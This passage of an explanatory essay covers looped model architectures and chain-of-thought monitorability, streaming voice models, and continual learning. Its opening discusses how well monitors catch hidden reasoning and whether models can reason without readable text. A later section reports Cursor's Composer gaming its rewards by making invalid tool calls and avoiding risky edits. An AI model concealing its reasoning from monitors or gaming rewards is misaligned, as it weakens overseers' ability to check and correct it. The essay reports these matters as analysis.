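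The most reassuring result is that Astra apparently still needs a chain of thought that people can follow to solve hard problems. OpenAI gave it hidden maths problems that it normally needs 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor with full access detected every case in which Astra solved one. This suggests that Astra can't conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text. The institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning too, though it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning.

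### Did looping cause the decline?

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the rise in controllability during Astra's reinforcement learning. However, that statement doesn't cover the ability to reason without text, for which looping is a more plausible cause.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without a chain of thought, but so does lower perplexity in the base model, the network before later training. draganover also finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning. Since almost every improvement in pretraining lowers perplexity, models would probably become harder to monitor even if nobody used loops.

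The causes are hard to separate, as a rough calculation shows. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes research on open models suggesting that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can handle problems that take people twice as long. If that held for Astra, the institute's 8.6-fold increase over Sol would need about 2.3 times as many layers, which is consistent with Pachocki's statement. But one of the researchers, who wrote the essay, has little confidence in the exact figure, and repeated layers probably help less than new ones. OpenAI hasn't said how deep either model is.

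Looping may well have contributed to Astra's ability to reason without text, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. The evidence that looping caused the whole decline in monitorability is weak.

### Can researchers read the activations instead?

If models write out less of their reasoning, developers could try to read their hidden states. This has worked in limited cases. Much of LOTUS's latent reasoning was readable, but training had pushed its vectors towards the written steps, and the problems were school maths. A network that had learned its own way of reasoning might be much harder to read.

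The Jacobian lens works on models that nobody trained to be readable, such as Claude, but it detects individual ideas more easily than the reasoning that connects them. In looped models, researchers can also apply the output layer after each loop to see which token the model would write at that point. This shows how the model's conclusion changes from loop to loop, but not necessarily why it changes.

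According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, research on models' internal workings has so far produced few practical techniques for supervising behaviour. For now, these techniques can supplement the chain of thought but not replace it.

### Will worries about oversight slow looping down?

OpenAI says it won't accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gives no figure for the limit, so it's hard for outsiders to tell when the company has reached it.

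However, cost gives companies a reason to use less readable reasoning. A small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one, according to Inc. Russia's summary of earlier OpenAI research. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so a company that serves millions of users pays more for every request. Kahn suggests that hidden reasoning would also be harder for competitors to copy, but that is a weaker motive because OpenAI already hides most of its models' reasoning from users.

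The disagreement has also reached OpenAI's staff. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak and Balesni. Understanding AI reports that the three had been pushing for industry-wide commitments to keep AI reasoning monitorable. In a joint letter, they argued that companies that rely on monitoring shouldn't pursue developments that weaken it further. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this.

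Training might restore some of the lost ability to monitor models' reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a late training stage that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output, so that a reader can better predict what the model will do. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. It's unclear how well this would work on a model that can reason as much without writing as Astra can.

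Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. A standard that only limited loops would not cover a very deep model without them. A limit on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down would cover both, but it would also restrict general improvements in pretraining, which companies will be much less willing to give up than loops.

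Oversight concerns are therefore unlikely to stop companies from using a few loops, since a somewhat deeper ordinary model is about as hard to monitor. These concerns could discourage companies from using dozens or hundreds of loops, at least if they still depend on reading the chain of thought. So far, companies have given up little by holding back, because the published experiments give them little reason to want so many loops. Holding back would become much harder if someone found a way to make a hundred loops worthwhile.

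## Can one network run continuously instead of waiting for prompts?

Astra computes only when a person or a program sends it a request, however many loops it runs. On the single-network view, a superhuman system would run continuously without waiting for requests, much as a brain does.

### Three meanings of "continuous"

People call three quite different arrangements continuous, and the differences lie in what survives from one moment to the next.

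The easiest approach is to call an ordinary model repeatedly. A harness runs the model on a timer, perhaps once a minute, and gives it the latest messages and notes from earlier runs. Only the text has to be saved between runs. The harness may also keep the key-value cache to avoid recomputing it, but it could delete the cache and rebuild it from the text.

A streaming model receives a slice of input and produces a slice of output at fixed intervals. It trains on sequences arranged the same way, so its training data includes the passage of time. If each slice lasts a fifth of a second, a three-second silence fills 15 slices, whereas a chat model's transcript usually doesn't record the silence. Activations from earlier slices stay available during the session.

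The most demanding arrangement is an unbroken state, in which the network's activations never reset. Schmidhuber's ONE came close to this in theory. A recurrent network can do this because its state has a fixed size, but it must keep overwriting old information to make room for new. An ordinary transformer stores more activations with every slice, so it eventually runs out of memory.

None of these arrangements requires the weights to change during use.

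### From speech pipelines to Moshi

Much of the evidence on streaming comes from speech, where people notice a delay of half a second. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes two older designs. The original ChatGPT Voice used one model to transcribe the user's speech, a second to write a reply and a third to read it out. This was slow and lost information between the models. Advanced Voice Mode used one model that took in and produced sound directly, but it still had to wait for the user to finish speaking. It judged this from silence, so it could reply too early when the user paused to think.

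Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, blame a tiny separate model, called a turn detector, for cutting users off when it guessed too soon that they had finished speaking. When it guessed too late, the reply felt sluggish, because the much larger language model couldn't start until the detector had guessed.

A single speech model can still be turn-based, and a system made of separate models can run at regular time intervals. For example, DuplexCascade, which *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs* (2026) cites, uses separate models to recognise speech, generate text and produce speech, but runs them in very short turns without a detector for speech and silence.

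Moshi, which Défossez and colleagues released in 2024, was an early full-duplex model, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. It works in steps of 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 a second. According to *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025), each step covers three streams of tokens: the user's voice, Moshi's own voice, and the text of what Moshi is saying. A separate program called Mimi compresses each 80 milliseconds of sound into eight tokens, each from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a second of sound takes 8 × 11 × 12.5 = 1,100 bits.

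In Moshi, one transformer reads all three streams and predicts the next text token. A second uses the first's output to produce the eight tokens of Moshi's voice, as *RetroThinker* (2026) describes. Most of the text tokens are blanks, because speech needs far fewer than 12.5 tokens a second. Moshi produces audio at every step, even if that audio is silence, so it doesn't need a turn detector. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that Moshi has a delay of 160 milliseconds in theory and about 200 in practice, and that its main transformer has 7 billion parameters.

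Moshi meets claim 3 while a conversation lasts. It only partly meets claim 1, because Mimi is a separate model and the main transformer learned from text alone before it learned from sound.

### How the interaction model works

Thinking Machines Lab, a company that the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in 2025, took the same idea much further. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models*, published in May 2026, describes a model that takes in sound, video and text and produces sound and text. It works in slices of 200 milliseconds:

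1. The software represents the latest 200 milliseconds of sound as a table of how loud each band of frequencies is, and a light layer turns the table into vectors. It also cuts video frames into patches of 40 × 40 pixels, which a small network turns into vectors.
2. These vectors join the end of a single sequence that already contains what the model has heard, seen and produced in the session.
3. The transformer generates the next 200 milliseconds of output, which can be speech, text or silence. A small component called a flow head produces the sound.
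4. The output joins the sequence, and the next slice of input follows it.

*Native Interaction Models* (2026) writes the resulting order as input₀, output₀, input₁, output₁ and so on. The software engineer Goedecke points out in *Thinking Machines and interaction models* that the model switches rapidly between reading and writing, so it doesn't literally listen while it speaks. In the company's demo, he sometimes noticed an uncomfortable half-second lag as it switched.

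The model has 276 billion parameters, about 40 times as many as Moshi, but uses only 12 billion for each token, less than twice as many as Moshi uses. Thinking Machines Lab trained the transformer, the input layers and the flow head together from scratch, which makes the model a much better example of a unified network than Moshi. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* suggests that the light input processing could miss fine visual details such as printed text.

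Even here, software outside the network controls the timing. The user's device sends each slice as a separate request, and the server adds it to a sequence kept in the chip's memory. This differs from repeated calling because the network was trained on timed input and its activations carry over from one slice to the next.

### What the company measured

Thinking Machines Lab compared its model with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, both of which let the user choose how much the model reasons before it answers.

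| Test | Interaction model | GPT-Realtime-2, minimal effort | GPT-Realtime-2, highest effort | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying | 0.40 s | 1.18 s | 1.63 s | 0.57 s |
| Handling overlapping speech (FD-bench v1.5) | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| Following instructions in conversation (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 26.8% |
| Questions about live video (QIVD) | 54.0% | 57.5% | 58.2% | 54.7% |
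| Spoken reasoning problems (BigBench Audio) | 75.7% alone, 96.5% with a background model | 71.8% | 96.6% (at "high", one setting lower) | 71.3% |

These are the company's own figures, except for the rivals' scores on Audio MultiChallenge and BigBench Audio, which came from Scale AI and Artificial Analysis. The comparison with GPT-Realtime-2 also makes the speed gain look larger than it is, because Gemini took only 0.57 seconds.

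The lead on FD-bench v1.5 is harder to dismiss. According to *DiffuPlex* (2026), the test, whose full name is Full-Duplex-Bench, contains 498 recordings: 200 of users interrupting, 98 of users making listening noises such as "uh-huh", 100 of users talking to somebody else and 100 with speech in the background. GPT-Realtime-2 scored only one point higher at its highest reasoning setting than at its minimal one. Extra reasoning about each turn apparently can't make up for perception that is organised around finished turns.

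### What the background model reveals

A separate background model, which doesn't run on the 200-millisecond clock, can reason at length, search the web and use tools. The interaction model sends it the whole conversation, keeps talking to the user, and adds the results to the conversation as they arrive. On BigBench Audio, adding the background model cut the interaction model's error rate from 24.3% to 3.5%.

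The gap seems to show how much extra thinking time helps, whichever network does the thinking. GPT-Realtime-2 made almost the same jump, from 71.8% to 96.6%, at a higher reasoning setting, so the gap doesn't establish that fast response and long reasoning need two networks. A turn-based model can stop and reason while the user waits, but a streaming model has to produce something every fifth of a second.

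Two copies of the same weights could also share the work, with one running in real time and the other reasoning at its own pace. That would arguably still be a unified network if developers trained it for both jobs together. Thinking Machines Lab hasn't disclosed its background model's design, so it's unclear whether the company does anything like this. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026) describes the interaction and background models as jointly trained, but the company's announcement makes that claim only about the interaction model's own components.

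The arrangement also fits poorly with the company's use of Sutton's bitter lesson. Thinking Machines Lab argues that general learning will outperform hand-built harnesses for detecting turns, and its results on interruptions support this. Yet it built its own system around a division between talking and thinking. Goedecke thinks this is probably both because the background model was an easy way to get impressive scores and because a model fast enough for conversation needs somewhere to send hard problems.

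### How much thought fits into a slice?

If a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds, at most 20 passes fit into a 200-millisecond slice. If producing speech takes ten of them, ten are left for private reasoning. A 5,000-token chain of thought would then take 500 slices, or 100 seconds, which may be tolerable if the model keeps talking. But a network with twice as many layers would need about 20 milliseconds per pass, so speech would fill every slice and leave no time for reasoning.

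Timing is more complicated in real systems, because reading the input also takes time and a server can overlap some of the work. Still, the limit already matters in practice. Thinking Machines Lab says it has larger pretrained models but can't yet run them fast enough for this use.

One way round the limit is to reason while the user is still talking. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* adds a chain of thought to a model of Moshi's kind, whose text stream would otherwise be mostly blank. At one text token per step, a 30-second question leaves room for 375 tokens of reasoning, which is plenty for a school maths problem. The longest of the hidden maths problems that OpenAI gave Astra, at 32,000 tokens, would take 43 minutes at the same rate.

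Latent reasoning could be more useful here than in ordinary chat. LOTUS took about 133 milliseconds to reason through a school maths problem, which would fit into a single 200-millisecond slice. However, it had only 3 billion parameters, no other input to process, and a fixed number of reasoning steps.

Longer slices would also leave more time for computation. *D2* (2026) describes a way to convert turn-based speech models into full-duplex ones and tests the same converted model with slices of different lengths.

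| Slice length | Quality of replies (1 to 5) | Delay before replying |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 4.56 | 0.52 s |
| 160 ms | 4.67 | 0.54 s |
| 320 ms | 4.61 | 0.71 s |
| 640 ms | 4.62 | 1.01 s |
| 1,040 ms | 4.84 | 1.38 s |

Making the slices 13 times as long improved quality by only 0.28 points, and most of that gain came at the very end. Short slices therefore seem to do little harm in ordinary conversation. But the test used everyday exchanges after interruptions, and the tight schedule might reduce quality more on hard problems.

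### Memory for an hour of sound and video

An hour contains 3,600 ÷ 0.2 = 18,000 slices of input and as many of output. Suppose each input slice contains one video frame of 400 × 400 pixels, which makes 100 patches, and that sound takes five tokens in each direction. The model then adds 110 tokens per slice, or nearly 2 million an hour, and a context window of a million tokens fills up in about half an hour. Sound alone would add 180,000 tokens an hour and fill the same window in five and a half hours. (The token counts are assumptions, since Thinking Machines Lab hasn't published its own.)

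Storing the activations is even harder. A 32-layer model that stores 4.2 million bits per position, or about half a megabyte, would need roughly a terabyte for an hour of video. Many models store less, but the total still grows as the session gets longer. Each new token also has to attend to a longer history, while the time allowed for each slice stays the same. Thinking Machines Lab says its design handles short and medium sessions well, but that it is still working on very long ones.

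OpenAI's GPT-Live voice models can continue a conversation without keeping an unbroken state. Uberti and Malkani explain that when the history gets too long, the system compacts it, which makes the stored activations useless because they belong to the old history. A second copy of the model therefore reads the shortened history while the first keeps talking, and the system switches over when the second copy is ready. The user hears no gap, but the network's new state is rebuilt from the shortened history and lacks anything that history left out.

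Streaming also costs money when nothing is happening, because sessions stay open and send data during silences. Uberti and Malkani found that they had to plan capacity around how many simultaneous sessions could process every slice of sound on time, not how many requests a chip could handle. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists the voice model at $0.05 a minute. At that price, running one model day and night costs $72 a day, or about $26,000 a year, excluding the cost of any reasoning it hands to another model.

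### What has appeared since May 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-Live in July, and it quickly became the most widely available system of this kind, though it had no video at launch. It decides many times a second whether to speak, wait, interrupt or call a tool, and it passes harder questions to a separate model. That model was GPT-5.5 in July, and the developer version released in September can use GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI presents this division as a strength because it can switch to a better reasoning model whenever it has one. The surrounding software still needs turns, so a server divides the overlapping speech into separate messages for the chat window and some safety checks.

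OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than its turn-based predecessor, GPT-Realtime-2.1. Speak, a language-learning company quoted by OpenAI as a customer, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems did. Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑Live*, called the model "very impressive" after a few weeks of preview access. These reports suggest that conversation improved, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the streaming design.

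In October 2026, Jack Dorsey's payments company, Block, announced Dessa, a full-duplex model that Block says it trained only on human speech, with no text. If that holds up, Dessa would be an unusually pure example of a network that doesn't depend on written words. But The Indian Express' *Jack Dorsey’s Block unveils new voice AI model* (2026) notes that Block had published no evaluation or parameter count, so we can't tell how well Dessa reasons.

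Salesforce's Launa-Omni keeps a separate speech generator and a system that detects the end of each turn. The Indian Express' *What Is Launa-Omni?* reports that it scored 59.69% on Audio MultiChallenge by Salesforce's own count, compared with the interaction model's 43.4%. Launa-Omni is five months newer, so the comparison is weak evidence of which design is better, but its partly modular design didn't prevent a good score.

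Thinking Machines Lab said in May that it planned to release larger interaction models before the end of the year. Its Inkling 2 Small, announced in November, has 594 billion parameters but isn't a larger version of the model from May. It is meant for coding and other long tasks, and The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports that it doesn't support audio.

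Independent testing is only beginning. In *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offered outside researchers $100,000 each for work on topics including fairer evaluations. *What Did I Just Say?* (2026) notes that researchers haven't agreed on how to test full-duplex speech. *DuplexAct* (2026), a benchmark aimed at frontier models, scores eight actions, including taking a turn, waiting, ignoring irrelevant speech and recovering after an interruption. These skills are useful, but a model could master them all and still be unable to solve a difficult problem.

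### Better timing or better problem-solving?

So far, streaming has mainly improved timing. Without its background model, the interaction model did worse on BigBench Audio than GPT-Realtime-1.5, an older turn-based model that scored 81.4%. It also scored lower than both versions of GPT-Realtime-2 on questions about live video, where continuous perception might be expected to help.

That isn't surprising for problems someone can state completely in advance. A mathematician's question doesn't change while the model works on it, so a model that starts when the question arrives loses nothing by having been idle. Running without prompts doesn't provide more time to think either, because a prompted agent can also work for hours.

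Streaming matters more when a task requires responding to events as they happen. Thinking Machines Lab tested whether models could count exercise repetitions aloud as a video played, answer a question at the moment the answer became visible, or correct a speaker in mid-sentence. It reports that GPT-Realtime-2 and the other models it tried stayed silent or gave wrong answers. Software built around a model could handle some of this. A phone timer can remind somebody to breathe every four seconds, and a program could show a video frame to an ordinary model five times a second. But someone would have to build separate software for each task, and a general model would have to recognise unforeseen events without it. Prompt responses could be important in surgery, teaching or running a laboratory, where a correct answer may be worthless if it comes two seconds late.

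Running continuously may also improve problem-solving indirectly. Thinking Machines Lab argues that people can rarely specify what they want in advance, so they will share more of their knowledge with a model that lets them interrupt and point things out. It quotes a model card (a developer's report on its own model) in which users found a coding model too slow for working side by side, while long autonomous runs in a harness brought out more of its ability. The company blames the turn-based interface, but the observation also fits the view that, at least for coding, uninterrupted reasoning is worth more than quick conversation. Giving people the same reasoning model with and without a streaming front end, and comparing the work they finish on real projects, could help decide between these explanations.

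Even that test wouldn't cover an unbroken state, which might help a network keep track of a project for months without rereading its notes. GPT-Live can't provide evidence on whether it would help because it replaces its stored activations whenever it compacts a conversation.

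## Would a continuously running network have to keep learning?

A network that ran for months would meet people, software and experimental results that its training data didn't contain. Running continuously exposes it to this information but doesn't make it keep any. Suppose the network manages a laboratory and discovers that one instrument reads 2% too high. It could keep that discovery in any of these places:

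- **Its context**, meaning the tokens and stored activations of the current session. Models can pick up facts and even new skills this way, which is called in-context learning, but the knowledge disappears when the session ends or the harness trims the history.
- **Written notes**, which the harness saves and later searches for relevant entries to put back into the context. The searching is called retrieval.
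- **Its weights**, so that it corrects the readings without looking anything up.

Continual learning means changing a network's weights, or some other lasting memory inside it, after the main training. Almost all deployed models instead rely on their context and on notes to keep track of new information. A note is enough to record that an instrument is faulty, but it might not capture a technician's sense of when a reaction is about to go wrong, which is hard to put into words.

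### The case for lasting learning

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. Today's language models learned mostly from text that people wrote, which can't contain anything people haven't yet discovered.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that an agent must keep learning because of the "big world hypothesis", which they set out in a 2024 paper. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton says the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a very rough approximation. The best it can do is tune that knowledge to the part of the world it is in now, and retune it when it moves on. Javed gives the example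 of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet.

The interviewer objected that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting such simulators by hand, and that an agent should learn its own simulator from experience. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the more optimistic "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that training on enough varied data converges on the process that generates reality. If that were true, a trained agent could handle new situations without further learning.

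The big world hypothesis seems right about nearly all real work, but it proves less than Sutton and Javed want. It implies that an agent has to adapt, but not necessarily by changing its weights. It also implies that every agent, including every person, is far from perfect, and a superhuman system only has to do better than the best human specialists.

Sutton's own design is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a learned way of behaving that continues until some condition holds, such as walking to the door. According to NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, every component of OaK learns continually, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions. galtay's notes on Sutton's talk describe how the agent builds new features from its existing ones and ranks them. For each of the best features, it sets itself a subproblem, learns an option that solves it, and learns to predict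 what the option does. It then plans with those predictions. In the laboratory, the network might notice that a certain colour change matters, practise producing it, and plan experiments around it.

All of this happens while the agent is in use. In a lecture that The Tech (2026) covered, Sutton said that an agent must be able to get more complex at runtime as well as learn. OaK is still a plan, though. According to the notes, Sutton estimates that some steps can't be completed until continual deep learning works, and another has "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build OaK.

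### Can long contexts and notes replace it?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that broad training combined with in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He compared reading a million tokens to days or weeks of human learning. He said a new programmer might need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads the code into its context and starts work. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two anyway.

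Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel had called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in a 2025 blog post, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. Patel's example is his video editors, who spend months learning his taste and his audience's. He told Amodei that models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript, and that he can't help them improve as he would a person. He also thinks programming is a special case, because the code is a written record of most of what a newcomer has to learn.

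Patel's point about programming is a good one, and it suggests the answer depends on the job. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of text a day, a million-token context holds about a month of it, and six months would need more than 5 million. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context lengths are growing 30-fold a year. That rate would close the gap quickly, but Patel says context lengths have stayed in roughly the same range for about two years. Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem, mostly one of storing the key-value cache. But much of a video editor's experience isn't text, and live video fills a context far faster than text does.

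Notes take up much less room. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that notes and better use of long contexts will amount to a "prosaic" form of continual learning that becomes quite useful during 2026 and 2027. It also describes the common fault of models bringing up saved notes where they don't belong. In the essay's example, Kimi K2.5 still did this, while Claude ignored the irrelevant note. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares such methods to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. The analogy is fair, but it doesn't show whether notes can store skills as well as facts.

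### Why new training damages old knowledge

If notes aren't enough, the obvious alternative is to keep training the network by gradient descent on whatever inputs it receives. But training on new examples tends to spoil performance on old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even in a network with only two weights.

Suppose the network predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training has set w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. In the old task, the input is (1, 1) and the network correctly predicts 3. In a new task, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 4, but the network predicts 2, so its squared error is 4. The gradient for w₁ is 2 × (2 − 4) × 1 = −4, so a step size of 0.25 raises w₁ from 2 to 3. The gradient for w₂ is zero because the second input is zero.

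| Updates on the new task | w₁ | w₂ | Squared error on the new task | Squared error on the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| One | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 3.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Many | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The network has the capacity for both tasks, since w₁ = 4 and w₂ = −1 would solve them. Gradient descent doesn't find this solution because the new data doesn't indicate that w₂ needs to change. It does find the solution if the network also trains on the old example, which is called rehearsal. Schmidhuber's ONE used rehearsal for the same reason.

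Rehearsal also helps in real language models. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a model that learns several sets of facts in turn, with each weight confined to a narrow range around its original value. After five later updates, the model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set without rehearsal, and 84.8% when it rehearsed its earlier material with each update. Even with rehearsal, it recalled only 31.0% of all 3,000 facts at the end, compared with 61.2% for a model trained on all of them at once.

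Sutton says that forgetting is "totally curable". Part of his cure is to give every weight its own step size and have the network learn those step sizes, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. In the two-weight network, a tiny step size for w₁ would protect the old task but also prevent the network from learning the new one. The method can work only if a network has other weights that the new example uses and the old examples don't need. A very large network might well have enough of these. But Javed thinks developers would have to train a new foundation model from scratch with these algorithms, so the cure is untested at that scale.

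### Why a network can lose the ability to learn

Besides forgetting old knowledge, networks that train for a very long time can become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) tested for this with a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell apart two of the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, such as cats and houses. They trained the network on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, then tested it on 200 others before moving on to the next pair.

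On the early tasks, networks got up to 88% of the test images right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The tasks hadn't become harder, so the networks must have become worse at learning.

The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, to walk. With a standard reinforcement learning method, it improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed. In both experiments, many of the network's units had stopped responding to nearly all inputs.

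The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, replaces units that contribute little. The algorithm keeps a running score u for each unit:

u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the sum covers the weights that carry it to the next layer. From time to time, the algorithm gives the unit with the lowest score new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The network's behaviour therefore hardly changes at first, and the new unit is protected from replacement for a while so that it has time to become useful. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. Networks trained this way showed no loss of plasticity over 5,000 tasks.

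Dohare and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that lasting learning needs a random component and that gradient descent isn't enough. A simple penalty for large weights also kept the network learning for at least 5,000 image tasks with no added randomness, although the penalty worked less well on the walking robot.

It's also unclear how much of this applies to frontier models. The networks were small, and the researchers say that an equally systematic study of large language models would be far too expensive. Among the networks they trained to read handwritten digits, the larger ones lost less plasticity. They add that the problem may not appear over a small number of tasks. A model that gets a few hundred updates between one generation and the next might never lose enough plasticity to matter. Sutton's lifelong learner probably would, and continual backpropagation alone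 wouldn't stop it from forgetting.

### Updating a model after training

Some designs give the network a memory that is meant to change during use and leave the rest of its weights alone. The best known is Titans, from Google. According to *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026), it updates the weights of a memory module while it reads, guided by how surprising the new information is. In simplified form, the update is

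M ← M − θ·∇‖M(k) − v‖²

where M is the memory, k is a vector that acts as a label, v is what the memory should return for that label, and θ is the step size. If the memory already returns v, nothing changes. If it returns something very different, the change is large. Nested Learning, a 2025 proposal also from Google, extends the idea to several groups of weights, some of which update often and others rarely. Memories like these count as continual learning only if they last beyond the text the model is reading.

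In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) tested training an ordinary model on a book while it reads. After every 128 tokens, the software took one gradient step on part of the last quarter of the model's layers. A small Qwen model that could see only the previous 2,000 tokens had a loss of 3.093. Letting it see 32,000 tokens lowered the loss only to 3.091, while the updates lowered it to 2.922. Models that use a newer kind of attention, with a built-in memory that adjusts as they read, gained less than 1%, apparently because they already adapt in much the same way.

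A lower loss didn't mean that the model remembered the contents of what it had read. On eight tests with long documents, the model lost accuracy when it could see only the end of each document, and the updates recovered none of it. Saka concludes that the model had adapted to the documents' style and vocabulary.

Other methods change a small, chosen set of weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports two November experiments of this kind. In one, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. In the other, a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights, using practice problems to check the effect. Its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, but the model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions in the main test. Every session started from the original weights,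 so the gains didn't build on one another, as continual learning would require.

A model can also write its own training material and then train on it, as SEAL did in 2025. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a successor that also writes instructions about which of its parameters to change. It is rewarded for learning the new text and penalized for forgetting earlier texts. Rewriting seems to help because repetition teaches a model the wording more than the fact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models learned twenty facts in sequence, and they were better at using a new fact in unfamiliar questions after training on varied examples than after training on the same text repeatedly.

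Synapse, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses a second language model to write the training material. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers invented 41 sets of events for the years 2030 to 2035, so that no model could already know the answers. The second model turned them into news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers. Google's Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of questions correctly after training on this material, compared with 53.73% with one of the best alternative methods. The advantage was greatest on questions that required connecting several events.

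### Weight updates against text on the same tasks

Saka and the Synapse researchers compared updating a model's weights with giving it the same information in text, and text usually worked better.

| What the model had to use | Result with weight updates | Result with the information as text |
|---|---|---|
| New facts, asked about in a chat (Saka) | 30% recalled | 80% recalled |
| Material from earlier in a long document (Saka) | No better than seeing only the end | 6 to 50 points better than seeing only the end |
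| A rule the model had worked out, for two models (Saka) | 0.83 and 0.88 | 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Exact figures from invented events (Synapse) | Worse than search | Better, using an external database |

Writing facts into the weights by ordinary next-token training also lowered the model's score on school maths problems by 36 to 38 points. Saka taught the rule by a different method, which left the maths score unchanged. The model first used the rule in its prompt to label new examples. Training then adjusted a small set of added weights until the model gave the same labels without the rule in its prompt.

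So the training method matters at least as much as the decision to change the weights. But a model trained to imitate its own prompted answers can at best match them. The rule no longer takes up space in the context, though, which would help a network that had to store thousands of rules. Saka's models also had not been trained to use such updates. Saka cites other systems that had been, and their developers report better retrieval after tens of billions of training tokens.

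### Does any deployed model learn from its users?

The clearest public example is Composer, the model in the programming tool Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a roughly five-hour cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it. In a comparison on live traffic, the updated model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

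These improvements are small, though frequent ones could add up. Composer is also a strong model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that version 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8%.

Learning from users also taught Composer some bad habits. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It later learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Engineers noticed both habits and changed the rewards. They would have much less time to catch and correct such habits in a network that updated itself every second.

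Javed accepts Composer as a case of continual learning but considers it inefficient. Averaging over many users prevents any one person's data from wrecking what the model knows, but it also means nobody can teach the model something specific to their own work. Each version also stays fixed while in use, so the model learns in batches.

### A limit on unified networks or on everything?

Nearly every system in use, including chat models, agents with tools and robot policies, depends on models whose weights don't change as they work. The lack of continual learning therefore gives modular systems no advantage in principle. In practice they probably do have one, because they have better substitutes for it. The software around a model can store a note, check it against a source and delete it if it's wrong. Engineers can also retrain one part of a modular system without changing the others, whereas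 any change to a unified network's shared weights might affect all its skills.

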